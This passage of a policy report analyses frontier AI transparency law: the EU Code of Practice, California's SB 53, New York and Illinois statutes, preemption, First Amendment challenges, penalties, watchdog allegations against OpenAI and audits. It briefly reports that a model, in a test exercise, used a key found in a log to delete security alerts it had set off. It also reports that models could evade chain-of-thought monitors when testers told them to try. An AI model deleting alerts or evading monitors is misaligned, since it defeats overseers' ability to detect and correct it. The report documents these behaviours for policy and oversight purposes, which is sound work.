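The AI Office must keep all this confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act. Signatories need to publish summaries of the framework and the report only when, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company can therefore withhold most of the material from the public without breaking the Code.

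### What has the Commission done with its powers?

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it can request information, demand access to models and order recalls. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

Little is publicly known about how the Commission has used these powers, and no fine or recall had come to light by early December 2026. OpenAI initiated the best-known exchange by telling the AI Office about the July attack on Hugging Face, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The Institute contrasts this with assessments that American state laws may be ill-equipped for such events. The disclosure is only weak evidence in the EU's favour, because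 a company may disclose an incident without being sure that the law requires it.

Staffing could also limit what the AI Office does with its files. The experts who led the drafting wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people and complained that nobody there had the job of tracking frontier developments. Even a much smaller team would be far larger than the one California proposed for Cal OES.

### How much would each regime learn about the same model?

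In the earlier hypothetical example, a developer's model reached the company's threshold for help with biological weapons. Testers first got past the safety filter in 3% of attempts, above the 1% limit, and the company released the model once the rate had fallen to 0.5%.

In California, the public report could read: "The model reached our threshold for biological assistance. After improvements, our safeguards met their target." A reader would learn the conclusion but would have to look up the 1% limit in the framework. Cal OES would get no extra detail, because the confidential summaries it receives cover only internal use.

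The New York report could be identical, but the framework would have to describe in detail how the company chose and applied its limit. The office could ask for the figures if it adopted a rule allowing it to do so. In Illinois, the two sentences would have to be machine-readable, and from 2028 an auditor could look at the unredacted documents behind them.

The AI Office would receive all the figures, including those from the failed first round, and the company's reasons for thinking that 0.5% was safe enough. It would also see what tools and instructions the testers had, how they decided whether an attack had succeeded, and a few of their exchanges with the model. A biologist at the AI Office could use this to look for mistakes in the test, while a biologist in Sacramento could check only what the company had volunteered.

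The EU clearly asks for the best evidence, but it may not get the best scrutiny, because one office has to read the files and outside experts can't see them. The American reports are less detailed, but any scientist, journalist or rival can read them and complain. Developers that sell in both markets will have to satisfy both systems, and METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws on both the Code and SB 53, suggests that a single document can cover much of what they need. No regime requires what would be ideal for outsiders, a public report with the EU's level of detail that leaves out anything that would help an attacker.

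### Do the three state laws form a national standard?

Supporters of the state laws hope they will add up to national policy. Capitol News Illinois described SB 315 as part of a push for a "state-driven national framework". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says a common regulatory model is emerging from the three statutes. AEI's October 2026 comparison also groups the statutes around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

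Some critics expect the same result and dislike it. Will Rinehart, also of AEI, told the magazine Reason that any comprehensive AI law in California would "likely become the de facto national standard", because so many AI companies are headquartered there and the market is so large. One state's rules could reach everybody, according to an essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation, because no developer can afford to train a separate frontier model for each state, whereas a pork producer can build separate pens to satisfy Californians.

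That argument works best against laws that dictate how companies train their models, which these three don't do, but a weaker version still applies. Anyone in Texas can read a framework that a company posts for California, and a company that strengthens a filter to keep its promise will probably do so for all its customers. The template is also spreading. CSIS, a Washington think tank, finds signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that a draft federal bill, which would override some state laws, closely follows the same template.

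The state laws differ in their deadlines, filings and start dates, and Levi and colleagues call them an "emerging patchwork". A company can deal with most of these differences by following the strictest rule everywhere: report within 72 hours, write the framework in detail and make the summaries machine-readable. The administrative cost is modest for a company with over $500 million in revenue. The patchwork would become a bigger problem if New York used its rulemaking power to impose requirements that conflicted with another state's.

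The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged in September that no outlier state was about to set de facto national policy "across the AI stack", and that the few states considering rules for developers were mostly interested in transparency rather than substantive requirements. That judgement has held up fairly well. The three laws have standardised the topics a framework must cover, but not the level of safety it must achieve.

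The claim is therefore right about what large developers publish, but wrong about how safe their models must be and about enforcement. People in the other 47 states can read the public documents, but their officials have no right to the confidential ones, and their attorneys general cannot sue under these Acts. AEI's description of mandated transparency as the "right starting point" fits the evidence better than calling it a national standard. The level of the common minimum will depend heavily on California, whose law is the only one of the three already in force. If its Attorney General accepts a two-sentence summary of a biological weapons test, companies will have little reason to write a longer one for New York or Illinois.

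## Could federal law or the First Amendment displace these mandates?

Congress could override SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 by passing a statute, and a court could strike down parts of them for forcing companies to speak. Neither had happened by early December 2026, and no known suit had challenged any of the three laws. Congress is the greater threat in principle, because one statute could displace all three. A First Amendment challenge would more likely remove particular items from the required documents, although those include some of the most useful ones.

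### What can a president do to a state law?

Valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call pre-emption. A federal agency's rules can also pre-empt state law, but only if Congress gave the agency the power to make them. The president can use an executive order to direct executive-branch officials to sue a state or attach conditions to a grant, but the order can't repeal a state law or excuse a company from obeying one.

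President Trump issued such an order after Congress declined to act. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. TechRadar's *Trump administration wants to use federal power to challenge state AI laws* reported that a draft of the order attacked California's safety law for resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk. Trump signed the final version on 11 December 2025, and the only state law it singles out is Colorado's, on algorithmic discrimination. The text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives several agencies work to do:

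- The Justice Department had to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It did so on 9 January 2026, according to Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026).
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, including any that may compel disclosures in breach of the First Amendment. SB 53 is an obvious candidate.
- States on that list would lose certain federal broadband funds, which Mondaq puts at about $21 billion nationwide.
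- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would pre-empt conflicting state laws. Its deadline runs from the publication of the Commerce list.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.

In May 2026, the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* described the Commerce list, the FTC statement and the FCC proceeding as stalled. The FTC then voted on 1 July to seek comment on a draft statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The draft treats laws like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with a federal scheme. Even if the courts accepted that theory, it would hardly apply to SB 53, which requires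 developers to describe their safeguards and doesn't dictate what a model may output. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's law, but the state replaced it in May, before any court had ruled.

The threat to withhold money also has limits. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told Roll Call that the government can't freely change the conditions on grant programmes that Congress established (*State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order*, 2026).

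The White House can pressure states informally without any legal authority. In February, it sent a memo calling a Utah transparency bill "unfixable", without giving a legal reason. The bill, by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, would have required public safety plans and incident reports much like California's. Fiefia later withdrew it but plans to reintroduce it.

Scripps News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* reports that Trump has so far encouraged the companies to police themselves, while expressing some openness to guardrails. The White House Accord of September 2026 fits that approach because it is voluntary. A voluntary agreement can't override a state statute, so the companies that joined must still comply with SB 53.

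### What has Congress proposed?

On 20 March 2026, the administration asked Congress for action on AI regulation, with the central demand that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated the first detailed proposal, a draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating how AI systems are built. In return, large developers would have had to publish frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). On paper, those duties are tougher than California's, which include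 no audit.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers over how they disclose risks, submit to outside audits or report incidents. Those three subjects cover most of SB 53, although much could depend on whether a law already in force counts as "new". The bill exempts generally applicable laws, but LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* explains that a court would be unlikely to put SB 53 in that category, because it imposes requirements specifically on AI companies. Ordinary negligence law is much more likely to qualify.

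The November elections, in which Democrats won both chambers, changed the bill's direction. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum standard, displacing only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

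Under a federal floor, somebody has to decide which law is stricter. Suppose the federal rule gave companies 72 hours to report an incident, and a state allowed 15 days but protected more kinds of whistleblowers. A court could compare the two laws as a whole or clause by clause, and the answers might differ. Trahan had not released the full text by late November.

A federal floor is not certain to pass either. The current bill will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster. Trump, who wants a "minimally burdensome" standard, could also veto the bill.

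### Should there be one national rule?

The industry's main argument for pre-emption is that companies operating nationwide need a consistent standard. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) said that conflicting rules burden small businesses most and might drive some services out of a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA's chief economist estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions about AI adoption and productivity.

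This argument applies better to state AI laws in general than to the three transparency laws, because those three put their heaviest duties on companies large enough to follow the strictest rule everywhere.

Some opponents also invoke the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which courts have read to bar states from excessively burdening interstate commerce, even where Congress has passed no law. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) contend that proposals in California and New York risk imposing costs on other states that far outweigh the local benefits. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. The Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to California's pork rules in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. A duty to publish documents also interferes less with business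 in other states than those rules, which govern how pigs are raised.

The best reason for a federal law is that a pandemic or a large cyberattack would not be confined to California. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad pre-emption, told the panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

Supporters of state action reply that Congress has had years to write such a law and hasn't. They also argue that states can test different approaches and respond faster to new dangers. Fiefia objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". A bipartisan coalition of 36 attorneys general made a similar plea in a letter opposing pre-emption in a defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*. Their examples were scams, self-harm and sexual role-play with children,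 so the letter is more relevant to consumer protection than to frameworks for catastrophic risk.

A federal law requiring audits and access to test results would probably do more than the three state laws together. If Congress blocked the state laws before setting a federal standard, only European rules would legally require developers to publish anything in the meantime.

### How does SB 53 make room for federal law?

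The California Legislature wrote that the Act "shall not apply to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". Federal law would prevail even without that sentence, but the words "to the extent" help California argue that if only part of the Act conflicts with federal law, the rest should remain in force. The Act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

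The option to report incidents under an equivalent federal standard is more unusual, because Cal OES may designate a guidance document that has no legal force of its own. Once a developer opts in, however, failing to meet the federal standard violates the California Act. The state could therefore enforce voluntary federal guidance against any company that chose it. The Act has no such option for frameworks or transparency reports, so a company that met a federal rule on those would still have to meet California's.

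### When may a state make a company speak?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. If a law compels someone to express an opinion, a court will usually apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws pass. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

Commercial disclosures get an easier test from Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. The state may require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial information" if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome. Ingredient lists and country-of-origin labels are standard examples. An intermediate test applies to some commercial speech that falls outside Zauderer.

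Two decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, show the limits of the easier test. X Corp. v. Bonta (2024) concerned a law that required social media companies to report how they moderated categories of content such as hate speech. According to a court brief by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that supports disclosure laws, the judges reasoned that a platform's existing terms of service may be commercial speech, but its opinions about those policies and its reasons for them are a different kind of speech.

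NetChoice v. Bonta involved a law closer to SB 53. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act required online businesses to assess whether their products might expose children to harmful material, and to plan how to reduce the risk. In August 2024, the Ninth Circuit held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions on a contested subject. The court reached this result even though the reports went to the Attorney General on request and not to the public, so confidentiality alone wouldn't protect SB 53's requirement that developers send summaries to Cal OES from a First Amendment challenge.

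A second NetChoice opinion, issued on 12 March 2026, dealt with other parts of the same law. According to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), NetChoice failed to meet the demanding standard for striking down two provisions on their face, but the court found others probably too vague to enforce. Developers might likewise argue that SB 53's undefined term "material modification" is too vague.

No court has applied these decisions to SB 53. The table gives a plausible sorting of its contents.

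| Content | Test that might apply | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses, restrictions | Lenient | Product facts, like those on a label |
| Test results and outside evaluators' involvement | Probably lenient | Facts about what the company did |
| Security, governance and incident procedures | Probably lenient | Descriptions of existing policies |
| Incident reports to Cal OES | Probably lenient | Mostly dates and events, though the company must say why the incident qualifies |
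| Capability thresholds and the adequacy of safeguards | Uncertain | The company must judge what is dangerous |
| Conclusions about catastrophic risk | Possibly strict | Closest to the reports in NetChoice |
| Justification for changing a framework | Possibly strict | Gives reasons for a policy, as in X Corp. |

California has a good answer on the last three rows. In X Corp. and NetChoice, the state was pressing companies to take a position on lawful material that people read and watch. SB 53 covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Developers choose their own thresholds and most of the wording, so a company that thinks the danger is exaggerated can say so.

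But developers must still assess their models against the state's definition of catastrophic risk, and the danger of AI catastrophe is politically disputed. A challenger could also argue that a framework isn't commercial speech, because someone choosing a chatbot subscription gains little from knowing whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon. California could reply with a decision cited in the nonprofit's brief, in which the Second Circuit upheld labels about mercury and its safe disposal that protected not only the buyer but other people too. Because the Second Circuit covers New York, that decision would bind judges hearing a challenge to the RAISE Act, while the Ninth Circuit's rulings would not.

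### What has happened to xAI's challenge?

The closest pending case concerns AB 2013, California's separate law on training data, which requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech, is too vague, and takes trade secrets without compensation by giving rivals a "roadmap" to xAI's methods (quoted in the National Law Review's *THE UNMAKING OF GROK*, 2026).

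On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that he found the trade-secret claim too abstract. But he let xAI sue before any enforcement, because the state had not ruled out acting against the company. A developer might likewise be able to challenge SB 53 before being penalized.

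The judge denied xAI a preliminary injunction against California's training data disclosure law, a temporary order for which xAI had to show that it would probably win. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* therefore goes too far in calling the decision the first federal ruling "upholding" a state AI transparency law. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where supporters of the law filed briefs on 22 July. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) lists the briefing as ongoing.

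A win for California would help SB 53 only partly, because AB 2013 requires companies to disclose facts such as the origin of a dataset, while SB 53 requires them to assess how dangerous their models are. A broad win for xAI would hurt SB 53 more, since a court that wouldn't let the state demand facts about training data would be unlikely to let it demand a risk assessment. xAI has treated the two laws differently. It sued over AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, and the nonprofit's brief cites a frontier AI framework that xAI dated the next day.

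The Supreme Court may change the rules first. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld, 2–1, an Oregon law that makes drug companies report pricing information. PhRMA (2026), the drug industry's trade association, argues in a June 2026 reply brief to the Supreme Court that the ruling automatically treats any compelled "product-specific" disclosure as commercial speech. On 22 June 2026, the justices asked for the federal government's view. Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, reads the request as a sign of interest in the case. The administration that will respond has told its officials to look for state AI disclosure laws that violate the First Amendment.

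If a court struck down part of SB 53, the Act's severability clause would preserve whatever could work without it, which could include incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Without the required risk summaries, transparency reports would contain little beyond product facts, though developers would still have to follow their frameworks. Losing the requirement to write a framework would weaken the Act most, because the Attorney General can't enforce commitments that a company never had to put in writing.

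## Who checks the documents, and have companies kept to them?

Only California's Attorney General can seek a penalty under SB 53, and no court was publicly known to have imposed one by early December 2026. The most specific accusations have come from the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that compares AI companies' promises with what they release. It says OpenAI broke the law with four releases in 2026, which OpenAI denies. Outsiders can't tell from public documents alone who is right, which is the main argument for independent audits.

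### What can the Attorney General punish?

A large developer is liable under California law if it fails to publish or send a compliant document, report a critical safety incident, or follow its own framework, or if it makes a false or misleading statement.

The Act bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they have carried out and complied with their frameworks. "Materially" means the error has to matter. Giving the wrong date for a test probably wouldn't qualify, but claiming to have run a test that never took place would. A true sentence can also mislead, for instance if a company says outside experts tested its model but leaves out that they saw only an early, weaker version. The rule also covers statements outside the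 documents the Act requires, so a blog post or an interview could break it.

The rule exempts a statement only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose an executive sincerely tells reporters that a model can't help with cyberattacks, but she hasn't read last week's test results, which show that it can. She acted in good faith, but a court might well find her statement unreasonable. A company that tested carefully and missed a danger should be exempt. Both cases would depend on what people at the company knew when it made the statement.

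The exception covers only statements. If a company honestly misreads its own framework and skips a safeguard, it has still failed to comply with the framework. Its honesty might reduce the penalty by making the violation less severe, but it is not a defence under the Act.

The penalty section also provides only for monetary penalties, not for court orders to withdraw a model or complete a skipped test. The Attorney General would have to seek such orders under other California laws, whose remedies the Act leaves in place.

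### How much would a penalty hurt?

The $1 million maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and 0.005% for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

Suppose the larger company has promised a test that would delay a release by a week, and the delay would cost it 1% of that week's revenue, or about $3.8 million. It thinks there is a 10% chance that the Attorney General will find out, sue and win the maximum for one violation. The expected penalty for skipping the test is then $100,000, far less than the $3.8 million saved. At the same 10% chance, the state would have to prove about 38 violations for the expected penalty to match the saving. A real company would also worry about private lawsuits and damage to its reputation, either of which could cost much more than the fine.

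The maximum penalty therefore depends on how violations are counted, which the Act doesn't explain. If a developer releases three models and omits three required risk results from each report, the Attorney General could argue for nine violations and a maximum of $9 million. The company would say that it made one mistake and repeated it, which would cap the penalty at $1 million. Counting each report as one violation would cap it at $3 million. The state could also argue that a single omission broke several rules, if it left the report incomplete, breached the framework and made the company's claim of compliance misleading.

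Counting each day as a separate violation would raise the possible penalty most. At $1 million a day, a 100-day breach would cost up to $100 million, or 0.5% of the larger company's revenue. But the Act sets penalties "per violation" and doesn't mention days. A company could point out that New York's legislators wrote a daily fine into the RAISE Act for developers that fail to file a disclosure statement, and that June's draft federal bill also set penalties per day. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that penalties could depend on a breach's duration as well as its severity. The Act mentions only severity, although a judge could reasonably treat a long breach as more severe.

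### Why does OpenAI have two frameworks?

OpenAI describes its approach to dangerous models in two documents. The *Preparedness Framework* is its own policy, which it began before any law required one and rewrote in April 2025. The company names the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, as its framework under SB 53. That document also serves as the public summary of the framework that the EU's Code of Practice requires.

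| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3, except for harmful manipulation, which has none |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
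| Safeguards | Specific safeguards for each level | "Appropriate" safeguards, not matched to tiers |

The two documents overlap heavily on cyberattacks. The newer one's definition of Tier 3 is almost word for word the older one's definition of Critical, and Tier 2 closely resembles High. They overlap less on loss of control. The older document includes tracking of self-improvement and a promise to research related dangers, such as models that undermine their own safeguards, but it has no High or Critical level for loss of control as a whole.

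Having two documents matters because SB 53 requires a company to comply with its "frontier AI framework", and the firmest promises may be in the other document. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote that if a model reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The Frontier Governance Framework contains no such promise. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above "acceptable" levels, but lets the company decide what is acceptable.

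The Attorney General could argue that both documents bind OpenAI. The company writes that together they "describe OpenAI's practices", and the newer one refers readers to an appendix of the older one for details of how OpenAI decides on releases. OpenAI could reply that it deliberately named only one document as its framework, and that referring to a policy isn't a promise to follow every line of it. Anthropic also separates its compliance framework from its voluntary policy, so a ruling on this point would affect more than one company. Either way, the ban on misleading statements applies to both documents.

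### What does the Midas Project allege?

The watchdog made its first accusation in February 2026, days after OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Its second, in September, concerned three later releases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

| | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Framework text | High cyber ability requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment (Preparedness Framework) | OpenAI estimates systemic risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers" (Frontier Governance Framework) |
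| Allegation | OpenAI treated the model as High but did not appear to have those safeguards in place before releasing it | The system cards give no tier for any of the four risks, including loss of control |
| OpenAI's reply | The safeguards are due only if the model also has long-range autonomy, which it did not demonstrate; the framework's wording is "ambiguous" | It is "confident" that it complies; the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and the newer document explains how its practices fit the law |

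### Did GPT-5.3-Codex need more safeguards?

OpenAI and The Midas Project disagree partly over how to read a table in the Preparedness Framework. One column explains why each ability is dangerous, and the next lists the safeguards required for it. According to the first column, a model skilled at cyberattacks could get past OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The second column lists protection against misalignment as a requirement without repeating that condition. OpenAI applies the condition there too, while The Midas Project reads the requirement as written.

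OpenAI's reading has some basis, since a safeguard presumably addresses the danger described next to it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis from April 2025, concluded that a High cyber rating "probably" triggered the misalignment safeguards. So a careful reader was unsure about the text ten months before anyone had a reason to dispute it. But Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, wrote on X that the text didn't look ambiguous to him.

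The Midas Project's better argument is that, if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nolan reports that OpenAI instead used the safety report released with the model to explain what it had meant. SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change to its framework, but a company that calls the change a clarification can argue that it has changed nothing.

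Even on OpenAI's reading, the company kept to its framework only if the model lacked long-range autonomy. The framework defines this as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a human directing it. OpenAI said that the model hadn't demonstrated this ability in "proxy evaluations" and that internal experts agreed, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

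OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) contains evidence both for and against the model having long-range autonomy. The company could not rule out that the model was able to automate cyber operations from start to finish, a capability close to the framework's definition of long-range autonomy. It also wrote that the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one exercise, the model set off security alerts, found a key in a log, used it to delete the alerts and then finished the task. But the model solved none of the long, multi-stage attack scenarios it was given by Irregular, a security lab.

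As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High for cyberattacks because it couldn't rule that level out. It didn't take the same precaution for autonomy, where it relied on the fact that its tests had not demonstrated the ability. If it had applied the cyberattack standard to both, it would have had a much harder time explaining why the extra safeguards were unnecessary.

The Midas Project's case also has a gap. The disputed safeguards are for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning use by OpenAI's own staff, so selling the model to customers doesn't trigger them. The group's reading of the safeguards column is the more natural one, but whether OpenAI broke this promise also depends on how widely its employees were using the model and under what controls, neither of which is public.

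### Did OpenAI have to publish risk tiers?

The September accusation rests on a weaker promise than the news coverage implies. The Frontier Governance Framework says OpenAI uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, doesn't assign particular safeguards to particular tiers, and doesn't expressly promise to publish a tier. Forlini, however, writes that under the framework OpenAI will give each new model a tier from one to three in each of four categories, and that each tier brings its own safeguards.

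The watchdog can make a stronger argument from the statute, which requires a large developer's transparency report to summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, and their results. OpenAI says in its framework that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when it decides whether to accept a model's remaining risk. If it did this for Astra, it had results to summarise. Otherwise, the Attorney General could ask whether it had followed its framework.

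OpenAI could plausibly answer that a summary can describe a result in words without giving the tier number. It could also answer that a loss-of-control tier wasn't yet practicable, because the framework calls most of those tiers "exploratory". The first answer works well for cyberattacks, because OpenAI rated Astra as Critical under the Preparedness Framework, and readers who compare the definitions can see that that rating matches Tier 3.

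Readers can't do the same for loss of control. The Romanian magazine Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* notes that Astra's documentation discusses whether people can control the model and describes a system that monitors for misaligned behaviour in real time. But the documentation doesn't give a tier, so the Midas Project says the public can't tell whether the safeguards are the ones OpenAI's framework requires. That overstates what a tier would reveal, since the framework doesn't match safeguards to tiers, but a tier would still show how serious OpenAI thought the danger was.

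Astra's tier for loss of control isn't obvious. A model reaches Tier 2 if it is about as capable as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI reported that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, which mostly means that testers had told them to try. It also reported that Astra was less likely overall than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break safety and security restrictions. A reader could reasonably place Astra in Tier 1 or Tier 2 based on these findings, and only OpenAI has enough evidence to say which is right.

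The omission looks like a weakness in OpenAI's reporting, but it is less clear that it broke the law. A court would have to decide how much detail a summary must include, and none has yet done so under SB 53.

### Has the state acted, and what about other companies?

In February, the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The state's closest publicly known step toward punishing a large developer is the lawsuit it filed against OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face. Some weeks before the lawsuit, the newsletter Last Week in AI had mentioned the Attorney General's investigation of the attack.

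In August, Constantin (2026) reported that, after the hack, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, an Act the company once opposed. The request is welcome, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI complied with the existing rules.

The best-documented accusations under SB 53 all concern OpenAI, but this doesn't show that other developers have kept their promises, because one watchdog chose where to look. Detailed promises are also easier to check than vague ones, so a company that wrote almost nothing down would attract fewer complaints. Other developers have faced different criticism. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to reverse its retreat from its promise to pause and to "restore credibility of commitments". This criticism concerns a weaker voluntary policy, not an alleged violation of the law.

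### What will audits add?

An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have settled much of the argument over these models by finding out how many employees were using GPT-5.3-Codex, reading the autonomy tests, and asking whether anyone had given Astra a tier for loss of control. These checks need no new science, but they do need an auditor whose questions the company must answer.

Illinois's annual audits will begin in 2028. An outside auditor will examine whether a large developer has complied with the law and with its own framework. The company has to publish only a redacted report, so the public will see the auditor's conclusion but not all the evidence behind it.

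The developer hires the auditor, so the auditor will have a financial reason to keep it happy. Accounting firms have the same problem, and after the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress barred them in 2002 from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. A similar separation would be hard in AI safety, because few organisations know the subject well and many of them also advise developers, as SaferAI did with G42.

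California's SB 813 and AB 1405 regulate auditors but do not require developers to hire one. Companies with good records have the most reason to volunteer. A company that expects a bad result can skip the audit, and it has more reason to do so because the Attorney General might later obtain the report and use it as evidence.

An auditor's approval has no special effect under California's SB 53. The Act has no safe harbour for audited companies, and it does not limit rights or remedies under other laws. A developer can still be penalised for breaking its framework after an auditor has approved its safeguards. Approval could help in a case about misleading statements, because a company that relied on a competent outside review can more easily argue that it spoke reasonably and in good faith. It would help much less if the company had withheld important test results from the reviewer.

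### Can a company pass an audit and still be unsafe?

An audit of compliance asks whether a company did what it said it would do. An audit of safety asks whether that was enough. Consider again the invented developer that promised to release its model only if expert testers got past its biological safety filter in no more than 1% of attempts. The two kinds of auditor would ask different questions:

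| Compliance | Safety |
|---|---|
| Did the testers really make 800 attempts, and did four succeed? | Were the testers as skilled and persistent as a real attacker? |
| Did the company test the version it released? | Could someone remove the filter or find another way around it? |
| Did both executives approve the release after the filter passed? | Is a 1% failure rate low enough for a weapon that could kill thousands? |

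A company can comply with its framework and still release a less safe model than a company that breaks its own. Suppose one developer promises that its filter will fail at most 1% of the time, measures a failure rate of 1.2% and releases its model anyway. Another promises "appropriate safeguards", measures 15% and also releases its model. The first has broken its framework, while the second might get a clean compliance report even though its filter fails more than ten times as often. If newspapers report only that one company passed and the other failed, the public will draw the wrong conclusion about which model is safer.

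Compliance audits are still worth having. They are cheaper, need less agreement about the science, and catch companies that write excellent plans and ignore them. But they give companies another reason to keep their commitments vague. If a company promises to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and then doesn't, an auditor can do little more than record that the company decided it wasn't practicable. The framework's section on outside experts is no easier to audit, because OpenAI says only that it "may" seek their input.

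OpenAI has also proposed a way to make a safety case for training new models. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Mowshowitz doubted that the plan would be sufficient but thought that fully implementing it would put the company "miles ahead" of current practice. Unlike a framework of general principles, a safety case would give a safety auditor claims to challenge.

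### Could evaluators work inside the companies?

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. These "embedded" evaluators would work within the company, so they could see problems that an annual auditor would find months later and a pre-release tester might never see. METR, by comparison, had only ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5.

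An embedded evaluator could watch a model during training and see how the company's staff use it. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the evaluator might have known on the day of the release whether the missing safeguards were required, and might have been able to object while the company could still change its decision.

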